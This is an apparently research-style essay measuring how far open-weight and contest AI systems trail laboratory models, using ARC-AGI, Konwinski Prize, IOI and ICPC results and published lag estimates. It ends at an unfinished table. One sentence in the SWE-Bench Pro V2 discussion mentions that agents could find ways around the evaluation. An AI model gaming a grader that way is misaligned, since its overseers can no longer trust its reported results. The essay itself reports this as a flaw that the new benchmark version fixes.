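Some ARC systems do not use a pretrained language model. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won first place in the 2025 paper awards. It has seven million parameters, less than a five-hundredth as many as NVARC's model. It starts with a guess at the answer grid and an internal state, revises the state several times, uses it to improve the guess, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-2 score is about the same as that of Claude Opus 4, the best laboratory model of June 2025, although the two were scored on different sets of tasks.

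CompressARC, by Isaac Liao, has only 76,000 parameters and receives no training before it starts on a puzzle. For each puzzle, it begins with random weights and searches for the shortest description of the grids, on the theory that this description will contain the rule. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card.

Such experiments cost very little. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model matched the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

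AlexNot, described by Case and Danger in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It uses hand-made detectors for patterns such as shapes and symmetries to guide the search, and has no neural network. It takes 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task, costs $0.000035 per task, and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. Case and Danger compare this with the third-placed entry of 2025, which scored 12.64% on the private tasks. The comparison slightly favours AlexNot, since anyone can study the public tasks while designing a program.

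Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's program and scored 31.53% on Kaggle, 2.6 points above the average for NVARC's released model alone. The combination may well help, but one run isn't enough to confirm it because identical runs of NVARC's model can differ by about two points.

The most surprising result comes from a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, which Faisal reports scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard. It did slightly better than Nguyen and Trinh's best run of NVARC's model, with about a fiftieth of the parameters. No laboratory model scored that high before the preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025.

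Counting the year or so between those two results as a diffusion lag would be a mistake. Gemini's abilities didn't pass into the smaller model by way of released weights. The smaller model's maker found a different route to 35%, and would have been able to do so if Google had never built Gemini. (The training puzzles could be an exception, if a large model wrote them, as one did for NVARC.)

People who inherited little or nothing have reached 24% and even 35%, so the date a contest entry reached those scores depends mainly on when somebody had a good idea. No system of this kind has come close to 85%. Frieder's entry needed a large model that Alibaba had paid to train, so it could not have existed before Alibaba released the weights. The lag of four to seven months at 85% is therefore much better evidence about diffusion than the lag of minus two weeks at 24%, though it still includes the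 effect of whatever the teams invented themselves.

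## Did contest entries lag at all on ARC-AGI-3?

Contest entries lagged about two months behind the laboratories' models if those models could keep a full memory of each game, but did not lag if the models had only their own notes. When the contest closed on 2 November 2026, the highest known score for an entry on hidden games was about 76%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness (notes only) and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter (full memory).

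The table shows the leaders at each date. All the laboratory scores are for the semi-private games.

| Date | Leading contest entry | Best laboratory model, Standard harness | Best laboratory model, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Aug 2025 | StochasticGoose, 12.58% (preview games) | — | — |
| 25 Mar 2026 | Contest opens | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% | — |
| 30 Jun 2026 | The Duck | Under 8% | — |
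| Jul 2026 | — | GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% | — |
| 3 Sep 2026 | — | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% |
| 2 Nov 2026 | Tufa Labs, 72.56% (private); Frieder, 75.56% (public leaderboard) | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% |
| 4 Dec 2026 | No new entries | Claude Fable 5.2, 81.2% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% |

The closing date comes from ARC Prize, and the December scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*.

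### Why the 2025 score is not comparable

StochasticGoose won a 30-day preview contest seven months before the full benchmark came out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists its score as 12.58%, with 18 levels completed, ahead of Blind Squirrel's 6.71% and 13 levels. The first official scores for laboratory models, in March 2026, ran from 0.1% to 0.5%. The roughly 25-fold gap between StochasticGoose and the best of those models is weak evidence of a lead, because the preview used only three hidden games and ranked teams by how many levels they completed.

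StochasticGoose played by organised guessing. Its developer, Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, describes the method in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026). A player can click on any of 4,096 cells or press one of a few keys. A small neural network learned which of these actions changed the picture, and the program tried those more often. It had time for about 100,000 actions, and Smit recalls that it solved two of the three games.

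ARC Prize then closed off this approach. The new games are harder, and a timer bar now moves even after a useless action, so a change in the picture no longer means that the action did anything. Above all, the score now depends on the number of moves. If a person needs 50 moves for a level and a program needs 5,000, the program earns 0.01% of the credit. StochasticGoose would probably have scored close to zero under these rules.

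### What the two harnesses keep

A language model's only memory of a game is what the harness sends it with each request, and each move in ARC-AGI-3 can be a separate request. Before moving, a reasoning model writes out private reasoning about what the objects are, what the controls do and what to try next. The official harness passed the model's visible reply to the next turn but discarded the private reasoning.

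After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI investigated and found that the model was working out the game afresh at every move, with only a record of past moves and some brief notes to help. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so about 42 grids would reach that limit.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retained the private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised the conversation when it grew too long, instead of deleting its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed. For comparison, it estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.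 (A score of 100% requires matching a fairly efficient human player on every level.)

If a model's memory no longer includes having tried a switch, the model will try it again, and every wasted move lowers its score on this benchmark.

A limit on moves may make this worse. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the benchmark, ARC Prize stops a laboratory model once it uses five times the human number of moves on a level. The foundation considers the effect negligible because such slow play would earn less than 4% for the level anyway. But players must complete the levels in order, so if stopping the model ends the whole game, a model that is slow to learn the controls on level one also loses every later level. In a five-level game, the first level is worth only a fifteenth of the total, so a model that would have played the other four perfectly could score zero instead of about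 93%.

### How much did the harness add to Astra's score?

ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The costs cover all 55 semi-private games and are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
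|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The adapter added 36 to 60 points at the same effort level, and the runs cost less. With the Standard harness, raising the effort level also reduced the cost, because Astra needed fewer moves and so made fewer requests.

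Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning was turned off. That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so a good part of the adapter's benefit probably comes from how it handles the rest of the history. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

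Constantin also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still 55 points in about two months.

However, the title of Constantin's article is an overstatement. In OpenAI's July test, Sol had much the same kind of memory and scored only 38.3%, even though the public games seem to have been easier for it than the hidden ones. Astra needed both the better harness and the better model to reach 99.9%.

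Other groups raised laboratory models' scores with more elaborate harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. This score is somewhat generous, because the team reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO agent system had raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, presumably also on the public games, since outsiders cannot run the hidden ones.

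Such results may not carry over to the hidden games. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

### How The Duck plays

Tufa Labs won the contest's first milestone prize, for the leading open-source entry on 30 June, with a program called The Duck. It runs Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model that fits on the contest machine. ARC Prize describes how it treats each game as a programming exercise:

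1. The program puts the state of the game into Python variables, inside a live session where the model can write and run code.
2. The model looks at the board as a picture, as a grid of characters, or through a tool that zooms in on separate regions.
3. It reasons about what it has seen, writes some code, runs it, and makes a move.
4. It looks at the result and starts again.

When the conversation gets too long, The Duck drops the oldest messages and keeps only its basic instructions and the recent history. This resembles the deletion that hurt Sol, except that anything the model has stored in the Python session can remain after the messages that created it are gone.

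Python also helps with planning. Once the model has a rough idea of the rules, it can write a simplified version of the game and run an ordinary search for the shortest route to the goal, without using any moves in the actual game. The model can also send several moves at once, which saves time in a straight corridor.

Writing code instead of choosing moves directly was unusual. The second-place entry, Reki, showed Gemma-4-31B pictures of the board and asked for the next one to four moves. It also kept a set of reflections, updated about every ten steps. Tufa found that its hand-designed tools made its model play worse, and attributed its gains to better base models and image input.

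The team also described how its agents failed. In one maze game, they often worked out that they had to line up two shapes and go to the exit, but stopped one move short. The last step looked as if it lay outside the maze, so they assumed it was impossible, where a person would have tried it. Agents also sometimes decided that the aim was to run down the energy bar.

The Duck uses Alibaba's open weights, but part of its design came from work on closed models. Smit names two earlier harnesses, Arcgentica and RGB Agent, as inspiration. Both used Anthropic's Opus models with no compute cap. ARC Prize likens The Duck's use of Python to the Duke harness, which let a model search its own past moves with code. Researchers with money for a closed model had found out what worked, and Tufa adapted it to a much smaller open model within months. Alexis Fox, who worked on the Duke harness, later won first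 place in the 2026 paper awards with colleagues for a method that keeps a game's full history and lets the model search it with code.

ARC Prize's announcement ranks the three milestone winners without giving their Kaggle scores, so it is hard to say how far ahead The Duck was in June. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, published a day after the milestone, a team member mentions 36%, but it isn't clear which system or games the figure refers to. If it was The Duck's score on the hidden games, the contest was well ahead of the labs' official results, since Sol scored only 7.8% the following month.

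### What changed by November

Tufa Labs later won the contest with 72.56% on the private games. Faisal does not describe the final program, so it is unclear whether it kept The Duck's design. The released models had improved, however. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which came out in August, is much larger than the model The Duck used in June, and teams had learned to compress it enough to run on the contest machine.

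Frieder used that model in an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The agent tests an idea about the rules with a short series of moves, then writes the result to a file. Over time, its files list the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out, and they also hold scripts it can reuse. The files remain when the conversation gets too long and the agent has to start a new one. The entry doesn't train the model on the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its files or the current conversation.

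Frieder also changed the software that runs the model to keep each session's state while the agent runs code. Otherwise, the model would have to reprocess the earlier conversation after each interruption, which wastes time on a nine-hour run. After six hours, one of the two final submissions switched to weights trained with reinforcement learning.

A contestant who runs the model can therefore build much the same kind of memory that the Provider Adapter gives a laboratory model. The Standard harness does not provide this memory, so comparing contest scores with the laboratories' Standard scores favors the contestants.

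### Who was ahead when the contest closed?

Frieder's score is the most comparable with the laboratories' scores, because the public leaderboard uses the semi-private games. On 2 November, Frieder's entry was 12.9 points ahead of Astra with the Standard harness, which appears to have been the best laboratory result with that harness up to then. Frieder's entry was 24.3 points behind Astra with the adapter.

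With only 55 games, chance could account for some of the smaller difference. The uncertainty would be greatest if every game were scored either zero or 100%. The standard error of the difference would then be 8.7 points if the two systems' results were unrelated, and about 6 if they had a correlation of 0.5, which puts the lead over Astra at between 1.5 and 2.1 standard errors. The true error is probably smaller because many games earn partial credit, but Frieder's score is also the highest of several submissions, which may inflate it. The entry was probably better than Astra with the Standard harness, and clearly worse than Astra with the adapter.

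By 4 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had passed both Frieder and Tufa, scoring 81.2% with the Standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that harness, slightly below Tufa's winning score, but 100% with the adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an even wider spread, from 49.8% to 97.5%. Judged only by the Standard scores, small teams appear to have beaten the newest models from both OpenAI and Google.

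Tufa scored 72.56% on the private games, which no laboratory model has been tested on. Fable 5.2 scored 8.6 points higher on a different set of games, and that gap could easily be due to chance or to a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

### What did each score cost?

Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, or $475 per game, and its best with the adapter cost about $19,000, or $342 per game. A contest entry is allowed nine hours on one RTX PRO 6000. Assuming such a processor rents for $5 an hour, the whole run costs $45, so Astra's runs cost roughly 400 to 600 times as much.

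Astra's cost is the price OpenAI charges for the model, which may be more than the computing costs OpenAI. The contest figure omits months of work and all the training beforehand. The difference is still too large for any plausible correction to remove. People were also far cheaper than Astra. The foundation paid its test players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to at most about $21 a game.

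Nine hours is not much time. An entry has just under ten minutes of processor time per game if the run covers only the 55 private games, and just under five if it covers both hidden sets. Human players took a median of 8.1 minutes when they solved a game. An entry that plays several games at once can spend longer on each, but the games then compete for the same processor and memory.

Nobody has published a run of Frieder's or Tufa's entry with more time, so we don't know how much of the remaining gap is due to the compute cap. Astra's results suggest that more thinking helps a lot when memory is poor and hardly at all when it is good, though this may not hold for a smaller model.

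### Is the lag negative, near zero or undefined?

With the Standard harness, contest entries reached the winning scores of 72.56% and 75.56% before any released laboratory model passed them. The first model to pass both was Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI says came out on 9 November. The contest had closed a week earlier, so its entries led by at least a week. Anthropic must have had the model running before its release, and measuring from that earlier date could erase the lead. At Astra's score of 62.7%, the contest was at most two months behind, and it was ahead if any entry had passed that score before 3 September.

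With the Provider Adapter, the laboratories had reached all these scores by 3 September. Measured from then to the close of the contest, the lag was at most 60 days. It could have been shorter, because the winning teams may have had equally good entries before the deadline.

The second comparison is the better guide to how fast the capability spread, because both sides have a memory of their earlier actions. The adapter is a general-purpose way of managing memory, whereas ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes Kaggle entries as "purpose-built" for the prize. An open-weight agent that wasn't built for the prize would probably have been more than two months behind.

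Counting custom harnesses would make the lag longer. With one, Sol had reached 95% on the public games by the end of July, three months before the contest closed. This is weak evidence for a three-month lag, because Sol might not have reached even 73% on the hidden games with the same harness.

The lag near the top of the scale can't be measured yet, because no contest entry has come within 20 points of the 99.9% that Astra reached in September. No entry won the $700,000 grand prize for scoring 100%. When the results came out on 4 December, contest entries were already three months behind Astra's score, and the lag will keep growing until one of them matches it.

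## What do programming contests and prizes show about the lag?

Open-weight systems reached gold-medal scores on olympiad programming problems two to three months after laboratory systems did, but the best-documented open-weight systems used far more compute than any prize with a compute cap allows. The Konwinski Prize restricted its entries much as ARC Prize and AIMO do, but no laboratory model is known to have attempted the same problems, so its results can't be used to measure the lag.

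### How the Konwinski Prize worked

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, announced the prize in December 2024, offering $1 million to the first open-source AI that could score 90% on a new version of SWE-bench. The benchmark's tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and file "issues" to report faults or request changes. The AI gets a project's code and one issue, and has to write a patch that resolves it.

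SWE-bench's issues and their solutions are public, so a model may have seen the answers during training. Konwinski (2024), in *konwinski prize*, explains that his team avoided this in their version by collecting the test issues only after the submission deadline, when nobody could change an entry. This is stricter than the ARC and AIMO contests, where the hidden problems already exist while teams are submitting. It also prevented teams from improving their final scores by submitting many times and keeping the best result.

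Konwinski's K Prize accepted only open code and open-weight models. *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Kaggle would supply computing to developers who couldn't afford it. The first round closed on 12 March 2025 with 616 teams (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). On 24 July, Konwinski announced in a tweet, reprinted in ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%*, that a solo developer from Brazil had won $50,000 by resolving 9 of 120 issues, or 7.5%.

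That figure counts only correct patches, not the wrong ones the entry submitted or the issues it skipped. A contest that deducts points for wrong patches would encourage teams to attempt fewer issues.

Nine successes are also too few to measure ability precisely. The Wilson interval for 9 out of 120 runs from 4% to 14%, and 9 was the best score among several hundred entries. If 616 entries could each resolve only 2.5% of such issues, or three out of 120 on average, the luckiest would probably resolve nine or ten. The winner's ability may well have been higher than 2.5%, but one score isn't enough to establish that. Konwinski was already preparing another phase when the first round closed, and it would take at least one more score on comparable issues to tell whether entries were improving.

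### Why 7.5% does not give a lag

Albergotti gives 55% as the best SWE-bench score when the prize opened. That score and the 7.5% prize score come from different tests under different conditions, so the 47-point gap between them doesn't show how far behind small teams were. Counting the months since a laboratory first passed 7.5% on SWE-bench wouldn't show it either.

The public benchmark was easier in one respect, because models could have memorised some of its answers. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset of SWE-bench on which most developers reported scores, and called it increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). However, *BenchChecker* (2026) found that removing the contaminated cases lowered the ten best scores on Verified by at most 11.8% of their value, a drop that would turn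 55% into about 48.5%. The effect was larger on issues that take a programmer one to four hours, where all ten scores fell by more than 20%. Contamination probably explains some of the difference, but far from all of it, unless the method missed most of the memorised cases.

The new issues may also have been harder, and some may have been impossible to solve. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because some SWE-bench tasks were faulty. Konwinski's team adapted SWE-bench's original method of collecting issues, so the team's test set could have contained similar faults. If a fifth of the issues had been unsolvable as written, a perfect system would have scored only 80%.

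Entries also ran offline on Kaggle under a compute cap, while teams on the public benchmark could use any model and as much computing as they could pay for.

The comparison is hard to trust, mainly because open-weight models outside the contest also scored far above 7.5%. During 2025, several with around 32 billion parameters resolved between 40% and 60% of SWE-bench Verified, some by making many attempts and choosing among the results. Most came out after the March deadline, so the Brazilian winner couldn't have used them. But the gap between the prize and the public benchmark appears for both open-weight and closed models, so most of it must come from the issues, scoring, compute and deadline, and little from any delay in capability spreading beyond the laboratories.

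The winning entry was fixed in March, but its score came out 134 days later. Comparing that score with the best laboratory score of July 2025 would therefore add more than four months to the measured lag.

### How an open-weight model reached a gold-medal score

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. In 2025, contestants had six problems worth 100 points each, divided into subtasks that earn partial credit. They could submit up to 50 solutions per problem and kept their best score on each subtask. About one contestant in twelve wins gold, and the 2025 cutoff for gold was 438.3 points out of 600.

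Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, describe how NVIDIA researchers passed that mark with gpt-oss-120b, without training it further. Their method, GenCluster, treats each of the 39 subtasks separately:

1. The model writes up to 5,000 programs for the subtask, and GenCluster discards any that don't compile.
2. The model also writes 100 programs that generate test inputs and 100 that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules. GenCluster keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it, until it has 100 inputs.
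3. It runs every candidate on these inputs and puts candidates with identical outputs in the same cluster. Programs that behave alike are probably right or wrong together.
4. The clusters then play a tournament. Each one is represented by the program the model reasoned about longest, and plays about ten matches against randomly chosen opponents. In each match, the model reads both programs and picks the one it thinks is better.
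5. GenCluster submits programs from the clusters with the most wins, starting with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest. It moves on once a subtask is solved and stops at 50 submissions per problem.

It scored 446.75, which would have placed 26th among the human contestants. Much of this score came from the tournament. With the same 5,000 candidates per subtask, submitting random programs scored 300, and ranking clusters by a majority vote on their outputs scored 314. Voting works better in AIMO, where a model often finds the right answer several times. On the hardest IOI subtasks, only a few of the 5,000 programs may be correct, so a majority vote passes over them.

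The score also grew steadily with the number of candidates, from 332.27 with 50 per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000, or about 57 points for each tenfold increase. OpenAI's own system scored 533.29 on the same problems, which would have placed sixth. If the trend continued, GenCluster would need about 160,000 candidates per subtask to match that score, more than 30 times as many.

GenCluster cleared the gold cutoff by only 8 points in a single run, and similar systems can vary by much more than that from one run to the next. The researchers also tested seven ways of choosing submissions on these six problems, whereas a human contestant can't try seven strategies and report the best. One of the seven, picking each cluster's representative at random, lowered the score to 406, below the gold cutoff.

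GenCluster could do this because the contest was over and the problems were public. It followed the 50-submission rule and used the official graders, but it didn't have to finish within five-hour sessions. Samadi and colleagues estimate that writing the candidates and running the tournament each took 7.3 billion tokens. GenCluster's run would take about 11 months at the 490 tokens per second that Qwen3.8-27B reaches on Kaggle's four L4s.

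### How many months behind were the open-weight systems?

We can calculate the lag at the IOI because laboratory and open-weight systems attempted the same problems. The same is true of the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams had five hours for 12 problems. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), a report on a model by the Chinese company ByteDance, dates those finals to 4 September 2025.

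| Problems | First laboratory gold | First open-weight gold | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI, August 2025 | GenCluster, October 2025 | About 2 months |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, December 2025 | About 3 months |

The DeepSeek result is the earliest open-weight ICPC gold that Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) list in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*.

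For the IOI, even two months may overstate the delay. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b the same month it announced its IOI result, so people outside the company had the necessary weights almost immediately. Building GenCluster, running it and writing the paper took two months, but someone with the same idea and enough processors could have reached gold in August.

But the two-month figure measures only the time to pass the gold cutoff, and OpenAI scored 533.29, almost 100 points above that. The lag in matching OpenAI's score is much longer. The best open-weight score on these problems in NVIDIA's later papers is 507.66, from March 2026. The latest of those papers dates from September 2026, so unless somebody else had done better by then, open-weight systems were still behind OpenAI's August 2025 score 13 months later. However, researchers have newer problems to work on, so a long lag on an old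 contest may mean that they lost interest in it.

Using the same problems also understates the laboratories' lead, because no system can solve the 2025 problems before 2025. In February 2025, OpenAI had already reported that its o3 model reached gold-level scores on the 2024 IOI problems. Counting from then would make the lag eight months. That figure is rough, because the problems and the cutoff differ between the two years, but it may be closer to how long gold-level ability took to spread.

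### What changed in 2026

Later open-weight systems needed far fewer attempts. The table shows their scores on the 2025 IOI problems, all achieved within the limit of 50 submissions per problem.

| Date | System | Programs written per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GenCluster with gpt-oss-120b | About 32,500 on average | 446.75 |
| March 2026 | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Up to 2,000 | 439.28 |
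| March 2026 | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Up to 5,000 | 507.66 |
| September 2026 | Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | Up to 1,000 | 468.2 |
| September 2026 | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | Up to 1,000 | 502.0 |

All the systems come from NVIDIA. The two September scores are averages over five runs, which makes them more reliable than the others.

The newer systems do better partly because they use the results of earlier submissions. GenCluster ranked its programs once and submitted them in that order. The model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) writes 40 programs, submits one, and uses its score when writing the next 40. Ficek and colleagues use five rounds of up to 200 programs and submit ten per round. They also give the model the whole problem rather than one subtask at a time, which saves many attempts.

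Training also raised Nano-CC's score. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion for each token. It scored 130 points in a single attempt before NVIDIA specialised it. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another open-weight model, raised this to 280. Reinforcement learning added 11 points, and the five rounds of feedback took it to 468. As with NemoSkills' entry in AIMO 2, most of the gain from training came from imitating a stronger model that somebody else had released.

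These savings bring an IOI gold much closer to what a capped contest could allow. If Nano-CC writes about 90,000 tokens per program, as NVIDIA's larger version does, six problems would take around 540 million tokens. Generating them at 490 tokens per second would take just under two weeks instead of 11 months. A model this small should run faster than that, but it would still far exceed a twelve-hour limit.

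On the 2025 ICPC problems, Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved 10 out of 12, enough for fourth place and a gold medal. It generated up to 1,000 solutions per problem and solved eight problems within 100 submissions each. A human team that submitted so many wrong solutions would build up large time penalties, because each one adds 20 minutes if the team later solves the problem. These penalties only break ties between teams that solved the same number of problems. This result is therefore good evidence that the model can produce correct programs, but weaker evidence that it can identify the correct ones.

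NVIDIA then unofficially entered a live contest, the 2026 IOI. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that the contest took place in Tashkent from 9 to 15 August and that the best of nearly 400 contestants scored 498.27. A version of Ultra-CC prepared for the event scored 535.4, against a gold cutoff of 361.12. It attempted the problems before they became public, without internet access, and had the same two five-hour sessions and 50 submissions per problem as the contestants. The main objections to GenCluster's result don't apply here, because the researchers could not see the problems beforehand or try several strategies and choose the best.

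The score doesn't look like a fluke. In five later runs with NVIDIA's general method, the model averaged 521.72, and its lowest score, 495.0, was within four points of the best human contestant's score. However, the IOI did not supervise the live run.

The contestants had one computer each, whereas NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 processors. Over ten hours, that comes to at most 7,600 processor-hours, or almost 1,300 per problem, compared with six minutes on one older processor for an AIMO 3 entry. NVIDIA still had to compress the model to about four bits per weight to finish in time. This lowered the model's single-attempt score on the 2025 problems by 6.6 percentage points but let it generate 3.7 times as many tokens per second.

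Whether this counts as an open-weight result depends on the date, because in September NVIDIA had only announced plans to release the version that competed. The starting model and GLM-5.2, which supplied the training examples, both had downloadable weights. Other people can therefore copy the method, but they can't run the winning model until NVIDIA releases it.

Ficek and colleagues believe theirs was the first AI system to beat the top human on any IOI problem set. If so, open-weight developers reached that mark before the leading laboratories, at least in public. That would be a negative lag, but I doubt it reflects what the laboratories' best models could do, because a laboratory that didn't enter or didn't publish its result has no score. NVIDIA also had an obvious reason to spend heavily on showing what its own chips and models can achieve.

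### What a clean measurement would need

The Konwinski Prize already had the hardest part of a comparison with the laboratories' models, a set of problems that nobody could have seen. Its organisers could have completed the comparison by running those models on the same 120 issues, provided the models dated from before the deadline and had no access to GitHub, where the project's own fix for each issue eventually appears. Sending the issues to the companies' servers would not have spoiled the contest, because the entries could no longer be changed.

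Using newly filed issues doesn't guarantee that solutions are graded correctly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an overhaul of another programming benchmark, in which auditors repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. On some tasks, the grade could be wrong, and agents could also find ways around the evaluation. The new version tests every patch in a clean copy of the software, so changes an agent makes outside the patch can't affect the result. It has the opposite weakness to the Konwinski Prize, because its problems and their fixes are older than the models it tests. A good measurement would apply this kind of auditing to newly filed issues. Those issues would also need to be difficult, since the leading systems now solve almost every task in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

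Each open-weight entry should also run twice, once under the contest's cap and once without it, on roughly the same budget as the laboratory's system. This requires the laboratory to disclose what its run cost, which OpenAI didn't do for the 2025 IOI.

The test set should also be larger. For a system that resolves half the issues, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 120 issues and 2.2 with 500.

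To estimate the lag from the scores, organisers would have to repeat the contest with new issues and rerun some earlier systems each time. If last year's winner scored 30% on the old issues and 20% on the new ones, the new set is probably harder, and the organisers can adjust for that. They can rerun an open-weight entry as long as somebody keeps the files, but a company can withdraw a closed model at any time, so they have to run it while it is still available.

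## Do measurements of open-weight models outside contests give the same lag?

Measurements outside contests give a similar lag. Most of those from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones, a range that includes the four-to-seven-month lag at a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Much of the spread comes from how the lag is measured, since the same model can be two months behind on one set of tests and almost seven on another.

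### The main estimates

In Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026, an open-weight model counts as level with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. Epoch AI tested this by redrawing its benchmark results at random many times and recalculating every model's score. If the open-weight model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the redraws, it counted as level. This rule favors open-weight models, and a poorly measured one can look closer to the frontier than a well-measured one with the same score.

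*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The index puts models from different years on a common scale.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares Chinese models with American ones. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

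p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI fitted these values to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

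The table adds two older Epoch AI estimates, which the Longterm Wiki preserves, and a second CAISI evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Source | Date | Open-weight models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Any size, benchmark by benchmark | 5 to 22 |
| Epoch AI | Aug 2025 | Small enough for one gaming card | 6 to 12 |
| Epoch AI | Oct 2025 | Any size, average since January 2023 | 3 |
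| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Any size, average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI | Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Raschka | Dec 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 2 at release, 3 by 3 December |
| Raschka | Dec 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | Almost 6 |

None of these sources gives a margin of error in months, but Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for its 8-point score gap in May 2026.

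The lag falls from about a year in the first row to three months in the third, probably mostly because the method changed. The October 2025 figure is an average going back to January 2023, so it covers some of the same period as the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI used the same index in October 2025 and May 2026, and between those dates the average lag grew from three months to four and the score gap from 7 points to 8.

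Raschka's two months and Epoch AI's four can also both be right, because an open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. If open-weight models always arrived two months behind and a new one came out every four months, the lag would range from two months to six and average four. A contest lag is closest to the figure at release, because it ends when an entry reaches the score.

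### One model, several lags

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Several groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have since compared it with earlier closed models. AISI's comparison is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Each lag below starts at the release of the closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched.

| Test | Closed model at about the same level | Lag in months |
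|---|---|---|
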